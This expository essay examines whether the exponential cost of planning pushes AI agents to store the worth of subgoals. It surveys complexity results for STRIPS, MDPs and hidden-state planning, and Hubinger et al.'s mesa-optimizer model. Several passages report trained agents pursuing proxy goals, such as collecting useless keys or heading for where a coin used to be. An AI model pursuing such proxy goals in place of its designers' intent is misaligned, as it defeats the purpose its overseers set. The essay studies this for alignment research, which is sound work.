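# Does the rising cost of planning force agents to store the worth of subgoals?

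## Planning, value and stored subgoal worth

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out a sequence of actions before taking the first one. The work this takes grows much faster than the length of the sequence. One argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is that capable agents must therefore divide long tasks into subgoals and remember how much each is worth. The argument adds that an agent can come to value a subgoal for its own sake once it has stored that subgoal's worth. Evan Hubinger and co-authors are among the sources of this argument.

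Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1999), in *Computational Intelligence*, describe a delivery robot in a building with a parcel in the storage room, a key in the mail room and a door to a laboratory. The robot can unlock the door only if it stands outside it and carries the key. If the parcel has to go into the laboratory and the door is locked, the robot can work out on every delivery that the parcel must pass the door, that the door needs the key, and that the key is in the mail room. Or it can remember from earlier deliveries that having the key is good, and go to the mail room without repeating that reasoning. Both methods lead to the same actions when the door is locked, but if somebody leaves it open, a robot that reasons through the delivery can skip the key, while one that relies on memory still fetches it.

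### How the search grows

A state is a full description of the situation, including where the robot, the key and the parcel are and whether the door is locked. An action turns one state into another. Its precondition determines when the agent can carry it out, and its effect is the state that results. The agent uses its world model to predict those effects. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* treats the simplest kind of decision as a search through such a model. Before acting, the agent looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that satisfies its goal.

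The size of this search depends on the branching factor $b$, which is the average number of options at each step, and the planning horizon $d$, which is the number of steps the plan must cover. There are $b$ possible sequences after one step and $b^2$ after two, so after $d$ steps the tree of possibilities has $b^d$ leaves, one for each complete sequence. If the robot has three options at each step, each further step triples the number of sequences, giving 59,049 for a ten-step plan and about 3.5 billion for a twenty-step plan. The nodes above the leaves add only about half as many again.

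By the same formula, the horizon that an agent can search exhaustively is the logarithm of the number of sequences it can examine, divided by the logarithm of $b$. With three options a step, a thousandfold increase in computing power lengthens the robot's horizon by only about six steps.

However, $b^d$ counts sequences of actions, and many sequences lead to the same state. For example, the robot can walk to the storage room and back again. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a search that fails to detect repeated states can turn a linear problem into an exponential one. Suppose the building has 12 locations. The robot can be in any of them, the key and the parcel can each be in any of them or in the robot's grip, and the door is either locked or unlocked, so there are 12 × 13 × 13 × 2 = 4,056 states. A search that records the states it has visited never needs to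 examine more than that, however long the plan. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects the robot can carry. Each additional object multiplies it by 13, so a building with ten portable objects, including the key and the parcel, has more than three trillion states.

### Value, and what an agent can store

The value of a state is the reward that an agent can still expect from there onward. Where the task is to finish cheaply, it is the cost still to be paid, often called the cost-to-go. If every step costs one unit, the cost-to-go $V$ of a state $s$ obeys

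$$V(s) = \min_a \,[\,1 + V(s_a)\,],$$

where $s_a$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. An agent that already has the right $V$ for every state hardly needs to search. It looks one step ahead, compares its options and takes the one with the lowest remaining cost. For the robot's twenty-step delivery that means sixty comparisons in place of 3.5 billion sequences. Someone or something has to compute the table first, of course, and the table is good for one destination only. Doing a computation once and reusing the result many times goes by the name of amortization.

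Few agents could hold a complete table of states for a building with ten portable objects, so it is natural to store something smaller. If the robot is twenty steps from finishing without the key and would be fourteen steps away if it were carrying it, the key is worth six steps, and the robot can store that number under "key". This number is a stored subgoal worth, which is a remembered estimate of how good it is to reach an intermediate state. The agent uses it without working out again why the state is good. Once the door is unlocked, the robot is thirteen steps from finishing with or without the key, so the key is worth nothing. A complete table would still be correct, because it has separate entries for states in which the door is unlocked. The stored number is wrong, because it doesn't record that the key's worth depended on the door being locked. A robot that relies on it detours to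 the mail room and takes nineteen steps instead of thirteen.

Besides a subgoal's worth, an agent can store the subgoal itself, such as "have the key", as a place to cut the problem in two. Poole and Mackworth call such places islands in their section on island-driven search. Their example is a trip between rooms on different floors, which becomes easier to plan once the route has to pass through the elevator on one level and then on the other. An island halfway along the robot's plan replaces one search of twenty steps with two of ten, or 118,098 sequences. Even if the robot does not know which of fifty candidate islands is the right one and tries them all, it examines about 5.9 million sequences, roughly one in 590 of the original total. The robot needs a short list of candidates for this, but no estimate of their worth. The list must be chosen well, because Poole and Mackworth note that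 inappropriate islands can make a problem harder or impossible to solve.

The agent can instead store a method, a fixed sequence of actions that the planner treats as one step (a macro-action). Korf (1985) proposed searching for such sequences, which he called macro-operators, as a general way of learning to solve problems, and used the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube to show why they are needed. The solved cube is easy to describe as a set of subgoals, but every known algorithm for solving it had to undo subgoals it had already reached, so an agent that never undid a subgoal would get stuck. A stored sequence avoids this because it can disturb the finished part of the cube and restore it by the end.

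Last, the agent can store a choice, such as turning left in a particular corridor when it lacks the key. It then has nothing left to work out and need not store any estimate of what the turn is worth. Stored choices and stored worth can even disagree within one agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to train an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent had an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates value. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. The actor kept going right and went through the wall in all 114 cases, so the two parts had learned different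 stand-ins for the coin.

None of the four is the same as wanting the key for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, defines an instrumental goal as an event that an agent tries to bring about in order to bring about another; a terminal goal does not depend on what follows from it. His essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a small formal model of the difference. Outcomes have utility, and an agent computes an action's expected utility from its beliefs about which outcomes the action will lead to. The model represents instrumental value only through those beliefs. For example, a man pockets his car keys so he can drive to a shop for chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. In this model, the worth of the keys is a shortcut in a computation, and Yudkowsky adds that an agent must sometimes discard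 the cached value and compute the real one.

So the open door does not fully distinguish the robots, because a robot with an out-of-date worth for the key and a robot that wants keys both go to the mail room. When they learn about the door, the first can correct the stored worth, which was a mistake by its own standards, but the second has no reason to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) expresses this contrast as two reward functions for a mouse in a maze. The true goal gives one point for each chest the mouse opens, which uses up a key; the proxy goal also rewards picking up keys. The two goals call for nearly the same behaviour in mazes with three keys and ten chests, but in mazes with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that follows the proxy makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

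### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place the argument can take a definite form.

1. The cost of planning by search grows exponentially with the planning horizon.
2. A wider range of tasks multiplies that cost.
3. The computing power available to agents does not keep up.
4. Capable agents therefore need subgoals, and need to store how much each subgoal is worth.
5. Stored worth can become a terminal goal, which the agent then pursues even where it no longer serves the original end.

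Steps 1 and 2 are claims about problems, so mathematical proof can bear on them directly. But such proofs usually concern the hardest cases in a class, and a particular problem can fall far below the general formula, as the delivery building does with its 4,056 states. "Multiplies" in step 2 covers two different effects. Going from one destination to a hundred multiplies the amount of planning by at most a hundred. If new tasks instead raise the number of options at each step from three to six, planning over a horizon of twenty steps grows about a millionfold, because the doubling applies at every step.

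Step 3 compares two rates of growth, so testing it requires measuring how long the tasks people give to agents are and what they cost to run. Exponential growth in computing power can support a planning horizon that lengthens by a small fixed amount each year. Under exhaustive search with three options a step, doubling computing power every year extends the horizon by about 0.63 of a step a year. If the horizon itself doubles at regular intervals, exponential growth in computing power can't keep up.

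The main reply to the argument accepts that the cost of planning grows exponentially but denies that capable agents have to face it in full, since better world models and better abstraction shrink the search. Poole and Mackworth observe that anything which reduces the branching factor or the path length can bring great savings. A good model reduces the branching factor by ruling out actions that won't work. If the robot can predict that it cannot unlock the door from across the building without the key, it can discard every sequence that begins that way. Abstraction reduces the path length. A planner that works with rooms and leaves out the details of steering might cover the twenty-step delivery in five moves, or 243 sequences, and fill in the rest later. Such a planner usually cannot guarantee the best plan, because it looks at only some of the ways to divide the problem. Useful abstractions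 are also hard to find. Knoblock (1991) complained in *Automatically generating abstractions for problem-solving* that the designers of planners had to build them by hand. The reply depends a good deal on how far machine learning has since taken over that job.

Step 4 claims both that agents need subgoals and that they need to store the subgoals' worth. The arithmetic of the islands supports only the first claim, since subgoals made the search hundreds of times smaller with no stored worth at all. Studies of people also support the first claim. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, by Correa, Ho and colleagues, proposes that people choose subgoals by weighing how good the resulting plans are against the effort of planning, and tests this on human behaviour. Testing the second claim requires comparing planners that store worth with planners that do not, on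 tasks of growing length. Puzzle solvers, chess and Go programs, learning agents and the insides of trained networks can all provide such comparisons. Because the claim is that agents *need* stored worth, a capable planner that works without it is stronger evidence than another planner that benefits from it. Some designs fall in between. *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) describes a conflict between efficiency, which favours computing goals in advance, and flexibility, which favours working them out anew. Its compromise is an agent that builds a hierarchy of goals from what it has learned and spreads out the work of building it.

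Step 5 requires evidence that an agent keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Yudkowsky doubts that efficiency pushes agents to do this. In *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, he disputes the claim that an agent with a terminal wish for resources will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them for some further purpose. He argues in an earlier essay that nobody needs a terminal value for opening car doors to avoid being stuck outside the car. Langosco and colleagues cite evidence for the opposite view, from earlier work by Singh and others, that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

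They also report the experiment closest to the delivery robot. An agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it. Step 5 predicts this behaviour. The experiment is weaker evidence for the earlier steps, because the agent was a feedforward network that mapped the screen image directly to an action, with no search through future states whose cost could rise. Langosco and colleagues suggest instead that the agent collected keys because they turn up more often than opened chests, which gave it more to learn from in training.

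## Proofs that planning gets harder with horizon and hidden state

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. It bears directly on the first two steps of the argument. The formula $b^d$ gives the computation needed for exhaustive search, but a cleverer method might need less. A hardness proof applies to every method, including those not yet discovered.

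### Planning as computation in limited memory

A problem is in the class P if some program solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the length of the case's description. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A program can reuse memory, so a small amount can support a very long computation. Thirty bits, for example, can run through about a billion patterns before one repeats. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a program can translate every other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

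Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that planning is one of these problems. STRIPS, a language for describing planning problems, represents a state as a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the robot has the key". Each action, or operator, has preconditions and postconditions (its effects), both drawn from this list. Bylander asked only whether any sequence of operators leads from the start to the goal when the situation is fully known and nothing happens by chance.

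The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. With $n$ conditions there are $2^n$ possible states, so the shortest plan has fewer than $2^n$ steps; a longer one would visit some state twice, and the planner could cut out the loop. To save memory, a planner can try every state as a halfway point and repeat the search on each half, remembering only the current chain of halfway points. This is island-driven search with every state as a candidate. In the delivery building, this planner would hold about a dozen states in memory but could need about $10^{47}$ checks, whereas a search that records visited states examines at most 4,056 states.

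The second half shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, by making a planning problem imitate a computer. Bylander used a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. A typical rule is that a machine in mode $q$ that reads symbol $x$ writes $y$, moves one square to the right and enters mode $q'$. One family of conditions records which symbol is on each square, and another records where the head is and in which mode. Three operators carry out the rule:

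1. If the head is at square $i$ in mode $q$ and the square holds $x$, make the condition "do $(i,q,x)$" true and delete the record of the head's position and mode.
2. If "do $(i,q,x)$" is true and the square holds $x$, replace $x$ with $y$.
3. If "do $(i,q,x)$" is true and the square holds $y$, put the head at square $i+1$ in mode $q'$ and delete "do $(i,q,x)$".

A further operator makes the goal condition, "accept", true when the machine halts with a yes, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. A machine with 100 squares, three symbols and ten modes can be in about $5 \times 10^{50}$ configurations, but its planning problem needs only 4,301 conditions and at most 9,000 operators.

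In this imitation, an ordinary machine leaves the planner only one useful operator at each point, so the effective branching factor is one and all the difficulty comes from the length of the plan. For example, suppose a robot faces a row of 30 switches, all off. It can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. Getting all 30 on amounts to counting in binary, which takes 1,073,741,823 steps with no choices along the way. Bylander's theorem thus shows that the computation needed for planning can grow very rapidly with the length of the problem's description, partly because plans can be exponentially long, but it does not show that a twenty-step plan is hard to find.

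Simplifying the operators helps little. The problem stays PSPACE-complete if every operator has at most two preconditions, all positive, and two postconditions. It also stays PSPACE-complete if each operator has one precondition and any number of postconditions, or one postcondition and any number of preconditions. The case with one precondition and one postcondition has been open for three decades. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) but not known to be in NP, and reports a computer search of small instances for evidence that short plans always suffice. Bylander also remarks that his results don't depend on the kind of planner, so hierarchical planners that work through subgoals and case-based planners that reuse earlier solutions face the same worst case.

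### Plans of limited length

Few tasks need a billion steps, so a more useful question is whether a plan of at most $k$ steps exists. If $k$ can be as large as $2^n$, the problem remains PSPACE-complete. If $k$ is at most a fixed power of the length of the description, the problem is in NP, because a program can check a proposed plan by stepping through it, though finding the plan can still be hard.

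Bylander shows this with a second translation, from a logic puzzle. The task is to make each of a set of variables true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A typical clause is "$u_1$ is true, or $u_4$ is false, or $u_7$ is true". In the planning version, one operator selects "$u_1$ is true" if the planner has not selected "$u_1$ is false", and another does the reverse. Other operators mark a clause as satisfied once the planner has selected a value that satisfies it. No operator makes a condition false, so a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose the values, and no known method avoids exponential work on the hardest puzzles.

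Requiring the shortest plan makes even simpler problems hard. Planning is then NP-complete when each operator has one positive precondition and one positive postcondition, and Bylander attributes the difficulty to choosing the smallest set of subgoals that serves all the goals. Suppose the delivery robot must open three doors. Key A opens doors 1 and 2, key B opens doors 2 and 3, and key C opens doors 1 and 3. The three keys are equally useful at the start, but once the robot has A and B, C is worth nothing. With hundreds of keys and doors, it is hard to find the smallest set of keys that opens every door. A stored number for each key would not solve this, because each key's worth depends on which others the robot already has.

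Trying every sequence of $k$ steps with $m$ operators takes about $m^k$ attempts. A better method might confine the effect of $k$ to a separate factor, so that doubling the number of operators would multiply the cost by the same amount whether the plan had five steps or fifty. Complexity theorists think it very unlikely that such a method exists for planning in general, because planning with $k$ as the measure of difficulty is complete for a class called W[2]. This result is closer to step 1 of the argument than Bylander's main theorem is, because it puts the horizon itself in the exponent.

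### Chance and hidden information

Real actions can go wrong. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of planning in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities and earns a reward. If the agent can always see which state it is in, it can compute the best expected reward over $h$ remaining steps from the values for $h-1$ steps:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s') \Big].$$

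Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, filling in one table of values per step.

The number of calculations in dynamic programming grows only in proportion to the horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. The robot can be in five locations, the laboratory has five degrees of tidiness, and four other facts are either true or false, which makes 400 states. The robot has seven actions. Each can succeed or fail, and three outside events (mail arriving, a request for coffee, the laboratory getting messier) may each occur at the same time, so an action has at most 16 outcomes. Planning over twenty steps therefore takes at most 400 × 7 × 16 × 20 =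 896,000 small calculations. Doubling the horizon to forty steps doubles that limit, whereas in a tree search it would square the number of calculations.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that computing the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, is P-complete. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, but using many processors in parallel probably cannot make this dramatically faster. The deterministic versions, which involve no chance, can be solved very fast in parallel.

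"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, however, and Boutilier and colleagues note that this number grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the problem. Twenty more yes-or-no facts about the office would turn 400 states into about 419 million, and the 896,000 calculations into more than 900 billion. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the best policy cannot be computed in polynomial time if the input is a very compact description of the system. For fully visible worlds, then, the proofs support step 2 of the argument better than step 1, because a longer horizon adds little computation as long as the state table fits in memory, while adding relevant facts makes the table grow exponentially.

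A table with one row per state no longer works when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the delivery robot cannot see from a distance whether the laboratory door is locked. It has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revise that belief after every observation. The best action now depends on everything the robot has seen so far, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite horizon with hidden state is PSPACE-complete. Considering only policies with a short description makes the problem easier, but it remains hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete. Even computing how much reward a given small policy will earn is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

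A planner that works out its next move when it needs one meets the horizon directly. He, Brunskill and Roy (2011), in *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions*, describe the usual procedure with the example of a helicopter guarding ships in a harbour that it cannot see all at once. The planner builds a tree from its current belief. The tree branches first on each action, then on each observation that might follow, and so on down to the search horizon. Working back from the leaves, the planner averages over observations, because it cannot choose those, and takes the best of the actions, because it can. It then takes one action, receives one observation and starts again from the new belief. With $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and a horizon of $H$, the number of nodes grows as

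$$(|A|\,|Z|)^H.$$

A search tree with four actions, three observations and ten steps has $12^{10}$ leaves, or about 62 billion. Without observations it would have $4^{10}$, or about a million. Macro-actions can reduce the branching from the agent's choices, but He and colleagues note that the $3^{10}$ combinations of observations remain. They add that this kind of search can be preferable to a stored value function because, in some problems, belief changes and the next reward are easy to compute while the value function is complicated to represent.

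Planning can become undecidable when the horizon has no limit. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and may act for an infinite or indefinite time. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a fixed set of states. It is undecidable whether any string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. If the letters stand for actions, a string is a plan for an agent that sees nothing. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that the question stays undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where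 only the probabilities of the starting state vary, so planning without observations or a limit on plan length can be undecidable even in a small world.

### Sampling and its price

If each further step multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, rewards beyond some horizon add up to almost nothing, and an agent that accepts an approximate answer can ignore them. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) uses this to plan in worlds with any number of states, even infinitely many, provided the agent can see its current state and has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

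For each of the $k$ actions, the algorithm samples $C$ next states from the simulator. It repeats this from each sampled state, down to depth $H$, where it assigns every state a value of zero. Working back up to the present state, it averages the sampled values for each action and takes the best action at each node. The number of samples does not have to grow with the number of states, because the algorithm only has to estimate the average value of each action's outcomes well, not the probability of each outcome. The running time is therefore on the order of $(kC)^H$, regardless of the number of states.

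The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, three samples of each and a depth of ten, the tree has about 60 million leaves, and three samples per action are far too few for the theorem's guarantee. If rewards are at most 1 a step, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the permitted loss is one tenth of the largest possible total reward, the theorem's constants require a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, which is more than $10^{870}$ calls. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the number of calls to its square root, and merging copies of the same state that appear at the same depth. Even with these changes, the number of calls is still exponential in the horizon.

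They also prove that an agent with only a simulator cannot avoid some exponential growth in the number of simulator calls. Consider a tree of depth $H$ with two branches at every node and a reward hidden at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing on the way down hints at the reward's location, so an agent needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find it. Correct values stored at each node would guide the agent there in $H$ steps, but the leaf must be found before those values can be known. If the reward moved between tasks, the stored values would be useless.

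Stored values can help a search more modestly. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner can replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates of value, and that the guarantee then depends on the largest error in those estimates. Discounting shrinks that error by a factor of $\gamma$ at each level. With $\gamma = 0.9$, estimates with a tenth of the error that zeros give save about 22 levels of search. In a tree with six children per node, that reduces the work by a factor of about $10^{17}$. The estimates cover states in general and need not involve particular subgoals.

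### What more computing power buys

The horizon of a tree search grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so at a branching factor of 10, a tenfold increase in computing power adds exactly one step. If a planner's computing power grew fivefold every year, gaining that step would take $\log 10 / \log 5 \approx 1.43$ years, or about 17 months. Each step in the hidden-state tree, which has a branching factor of 12, would take between 18 and 19 months. Going from a ten-step horizon to a twenty-step one at a branching factor of 10 would take a little over 14 years.

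The office robot can see its state, so the same fivefold growth would let its planning horizon grow fivefold every year. The calculation supports step 3 of the argument only for agents that have to search the full tree. The measured costs of deployed AI agents on longer tasks are better evidence of whether those agents have to.

### Worst cases and preparation in advance

All of these theorems concern the hardest problems in a class. Bylander cites evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and his own earlier work, in which most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise. He also found restrictions that make planning tractable in every case, such as limiting every operator to positive preconditions and a single postcondition. The planner can then make conditions true first and false afterwards, without having to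 go back.

An agent could try to handle a hard problem by doing the heavy computation once, in advance, and storing the answers. Paolo Liberatore and Bernhard Nebel have both studied what such preprocessing can achieve in planning. Bylander's logic puzzle shows the obstacle. In his version, each formula has its own operators, but it is easy to add conditions that record which variables appear in which clause, so that one fixed set of operators serves every formula of a given size. The formula then becomes part of the starting state, and an agent can prepare for as long as it likes, but it must do so before it sees the formula.

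Suppose the agent's preparation always produced a table of polynomial size from which the agent could quickly read the correct cost-to-go of any state. One lookup would then tell it whether a formula had a solution. A compact table of correct choices would also work, because the agent could follow it for a few hundred steps and see whether it reached the goal. In either case, a single short table for each problem size would be enough to solve every NP problem quickly. Complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP, because it would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes that they believe to be distinct. The complete table, with one entry for each starting state, does exist, but it is exponentially large.

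Hardness alone therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer stored worth to search. The argument about tables rules out a store that is compact, quick to read and correct in every state of every such world, but approximate values can still be useful, and some worlds are structured so that a small store is enough. One is the blocks world, a standard test for planners in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Finding the shortest plan there is NP-hard, but Bylander notes that a robot can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. To do this, it needs to remember the method but doesn't need to store any values.

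## When storing is cheaper than recomputing

Suppose a robot has ten options at every step, some steps take more effort than others, and the easiest route to its goal is twelve steps long. The robot plans by searching forward from where it stands, and we measure the computation by the number of nodes in the deepest layer of the search tree. Trying every twelve-step sequence then takes $10^{12}$ nodes. A search that also ran backwards from the goal would meet in the middle after about two million nodes, but this robot's model can't run actions in reverse.

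Now give the robot a list of places that good routes tend to pass through, with twenty candidates three steps from the start, twenty more at six steps and another twenty at nine. A search of three steps costs 1,000 nodes. One such search from the start finds the cheapest way to each candidate in the first layer. One search from each of those finds the cheapest ways on to the second layer, and so on until the last twenty searches reach the goal. That makes

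$$1 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 61$$

short searches, or 61,000 nodes, about 16 million times fewer than before. The robot has stored no worth at all. It works out which candidates are good by adding up the legs, and it can forget the answer once it has arrived.

Now suppose the robot stores the lowest path cost from each candidate to the goal. It searches once from the start, adds each candidate's stored number to the path cost of reaching it, and goes to the candidate with the lowest total. It then repeats the process from there. It reaches the goal in four searches covering 4,000 nodes, about 15 times fewer than 61,000.

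Each layer that a longer task adds requires twenty more searches without stored worth and one more with it, so both totals grow in proportion to the horizon. The ratio between them rises towards 20, the number of candidates in a layer, but never exceeds it. In this example, the exponential growth in step 1 of the argument is a very strong reason to have subgoals but only a modest reason to store their worth.

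### Where the exponential comes back

The count of 61 depends on merging routes. When several routes lead to the same candidate, the robot keeps the cheapest and drops the others, which is safe only if the rest of the task is the same whichever way the robot came. Suppose instead that each candidate is a storeroom with a different tool in it, and the tools the robot is carrying change the cost of every later step. Two robots in the same room with different tools then face different problems. The robot has to search onward from every combination of rooms, which takes

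$$1 + 20 + 400 + 8{,}000 = 8{,}421$$

short searches, or about 8.4 million nodes. That is still far below $10^{12}$, but it grows exponentially, because three more steps multiply the work by 20. Subgoals have lowered the effective branching factor from 10 to about 2.7 without removing the exponent. Doubling the horizon to 24 steps makes the difference plain:

| Method | Nodes for 12 steps | Nodes for 24 steps |
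|---|---|---|
| Plain search | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Subgoals, routes merged | 61,000 | 141,000 |
| Subgoals with stored worth, routes merged | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Subgoals, routes not merged | 8.4 million | 1.3 trillion |

Storing worth would save much more search here, since four searches could replace 8,421. But a correct store needs a number for every combination of rooms, which means 8,420 for the twelve-step task and more than a billion for the 24-step one. Storing one number per room takes little memory, but some of those numbers will sometimes be wrong, as the worth of the delivery robot's key is after somebody has unlocked the door. A small store is therefore least reliable in the tasks where storing worth would save the most search.

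Most real tasks lie between these cases. If only one fact carries over from the earlier route, such as whether the robot has a key, the robot can treat each candidate as two, one with the key and one without, and needs at most 121 searches. Each further yes-or-no fact roughly doubles that number.

### How often a goal has to recur

When routes merge, filling in the table of worth takes one search from each of the sixty candidates. For $m$ tasks with the same goal but different starting points, storing is cheaper when

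$$60 + 4m < 61m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m > \frac{60}{57} \approx 1.05.$$

Using the table takes 64 searches for one task, against 61 for recomputing, but only 68 for two tasks, against 122. With $w$ candidates in each layer, the table saves searches once the number of tasks exceeds $w/(w-1)$. This threshold is the same for any number of layers, so a longer task does not by itself make the table worthwhile sooner. The robot can build the table without extra searches, because planning the first task involves the same sixty searches and it only has to keep the results.

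If every goal is new, the table never saves computation, because it is good for only one destination and the robot would run sixty searches to get numbers it uses once. A change in the building that alters the costs has the same effect, because the robot has to compute the numbers again.

The cost of getting from a candidate in one layer to a candidate in the next depends on the building, not the goal, so the robot can reuse it for new goals. It can compute all 800 of these costs with forty searches. Each new goal then takes 21 searches instead of 61, one from the start and twenty from the last layer, plus some addition. Storing these costs also saves computation from the second task onward, but the store contains no estimate of how good any place is.

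The robot can also store choices. Dearden and Boutilier (1994), in *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, describe a planner for worlds where actions can go wrong. It searches a few steps ahead before each action, but it remembers the best action for each state it has searched from and reuses that action if it returns there. Dearden and Boutilier note that this speeds up planning considerably when the same or related problems recur, or when actions lead back to earlier states. The planner starts saving computation the first time it returns to a state. It stores only the action, not the action's value, though it does use estimated values at the edge of each search.

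### Two kinds of breadth

Step 2 of the argument is that a wider range of tasks multiplies the computation needed for planning. A robot's range can widen because it gets more goals in a building it knows or has to work in more buildings. More goals in one building favour storage as long as something repeats. A hundred recurring goals need a hundred tables, or 6,000 numbers in total, and each table reduces total computation from the second delivery to its goal onward. If the buildings have nothing in common, no table, distance or list of candidates from one can be reused in another.

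Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a small model of this second situation. They ask when training will produce a system that itself searches for good actions (they call it a mesa-optimizer) and when it will produce one that applies ready-made rules. They measure the work of selection in bits, where one bit cuts the set of possible policies in half, so ten bits pick one policy out of about a thousand. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and there are $N$ environments, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. The trained system can add $x$ bits by searching when it meets a particular environment, but giving it that ability costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training spreads what is left over all $N$ environments, while search at run time goes entirely into the one at hand. Each environment therefore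 gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest.

For a smooth $f$ with increasing slope, the best $x$ is where one more bit of search takes $N$ bits of training, or $f'(x) = N$, unless the budget runs out first. Suppose $P = 400$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With four environments, the best system does two bits of search and gets 99 bits from training. With twenty, it does ten bits of search and gets 15 from training. From forty environments onward, the whole budget goes into building a system that searches for 20 bits, leaving none for ready-made rules. Having more environments therefore favours search, and since stored worth is a kind of ready-made rule, this counts against step 4 of the argument.

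However, the formula counts the resources needed to build a searcher but not those needed to run it. A footnote in the paper does mention that limited computing power caps $x$. In planning, running the search takes most of the resources. Picking one sequence out of $10^{12}$ takes about 40 bits, and a robot that gets them by trying everything must search a trillion nodes. Each extra step of horizon requires another 3.3 bits and multiplies the work by ten. If the robot can search only a billion nodes, exhaustive search supplies 30 bits, and the other ten must come from elsewhere in every environment, however many there are. In the twelve-step example, the list of subgoals reduces the search from $2^{40}$ nodes to about $2^{16}$, and storing their worth reduces it to about $2^{12}$.

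Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on running time would push training to compute useful heuristics in advance. The stored worth of a subgoal is one such heuristic, so it is a candidate for the proxy goal that step 5 of the argument requires. They expect a preference for short programs to have the opposite effect, because the instructions for searching any maze are shorter than a list of turns for one long and complicated maze. Memorizing a twelve-step plan with ten options a step takes about 40 bits. A 1,000-byte search program is therefore shorter than 201 such plans for unrelated tasks, though it takes far longer to run.

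### Does every environment need its own policy?

The model's prediction assumes that what training learns for one environment is useless in the others. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument posted online, objected that more tasks can have the opposite effect. The commenter gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which does well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. When tasks share structure, each new one is another reason to train more, because the same training helps with all of them.

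It is easy to put sharing into the formula. If a fraction $s$ of what training adds is useful in every environment, each environment gets

$$\Big(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\Big)\big(P - f(x)\big) + x.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the factor in front never falls below one tenth, so a million environments favour search no more strongly than ten completely distinct ones. In the numerical example, the best amount of search levels off at five bits, well short of 20. Even a little shared structure therefore limits the effect of diversity.

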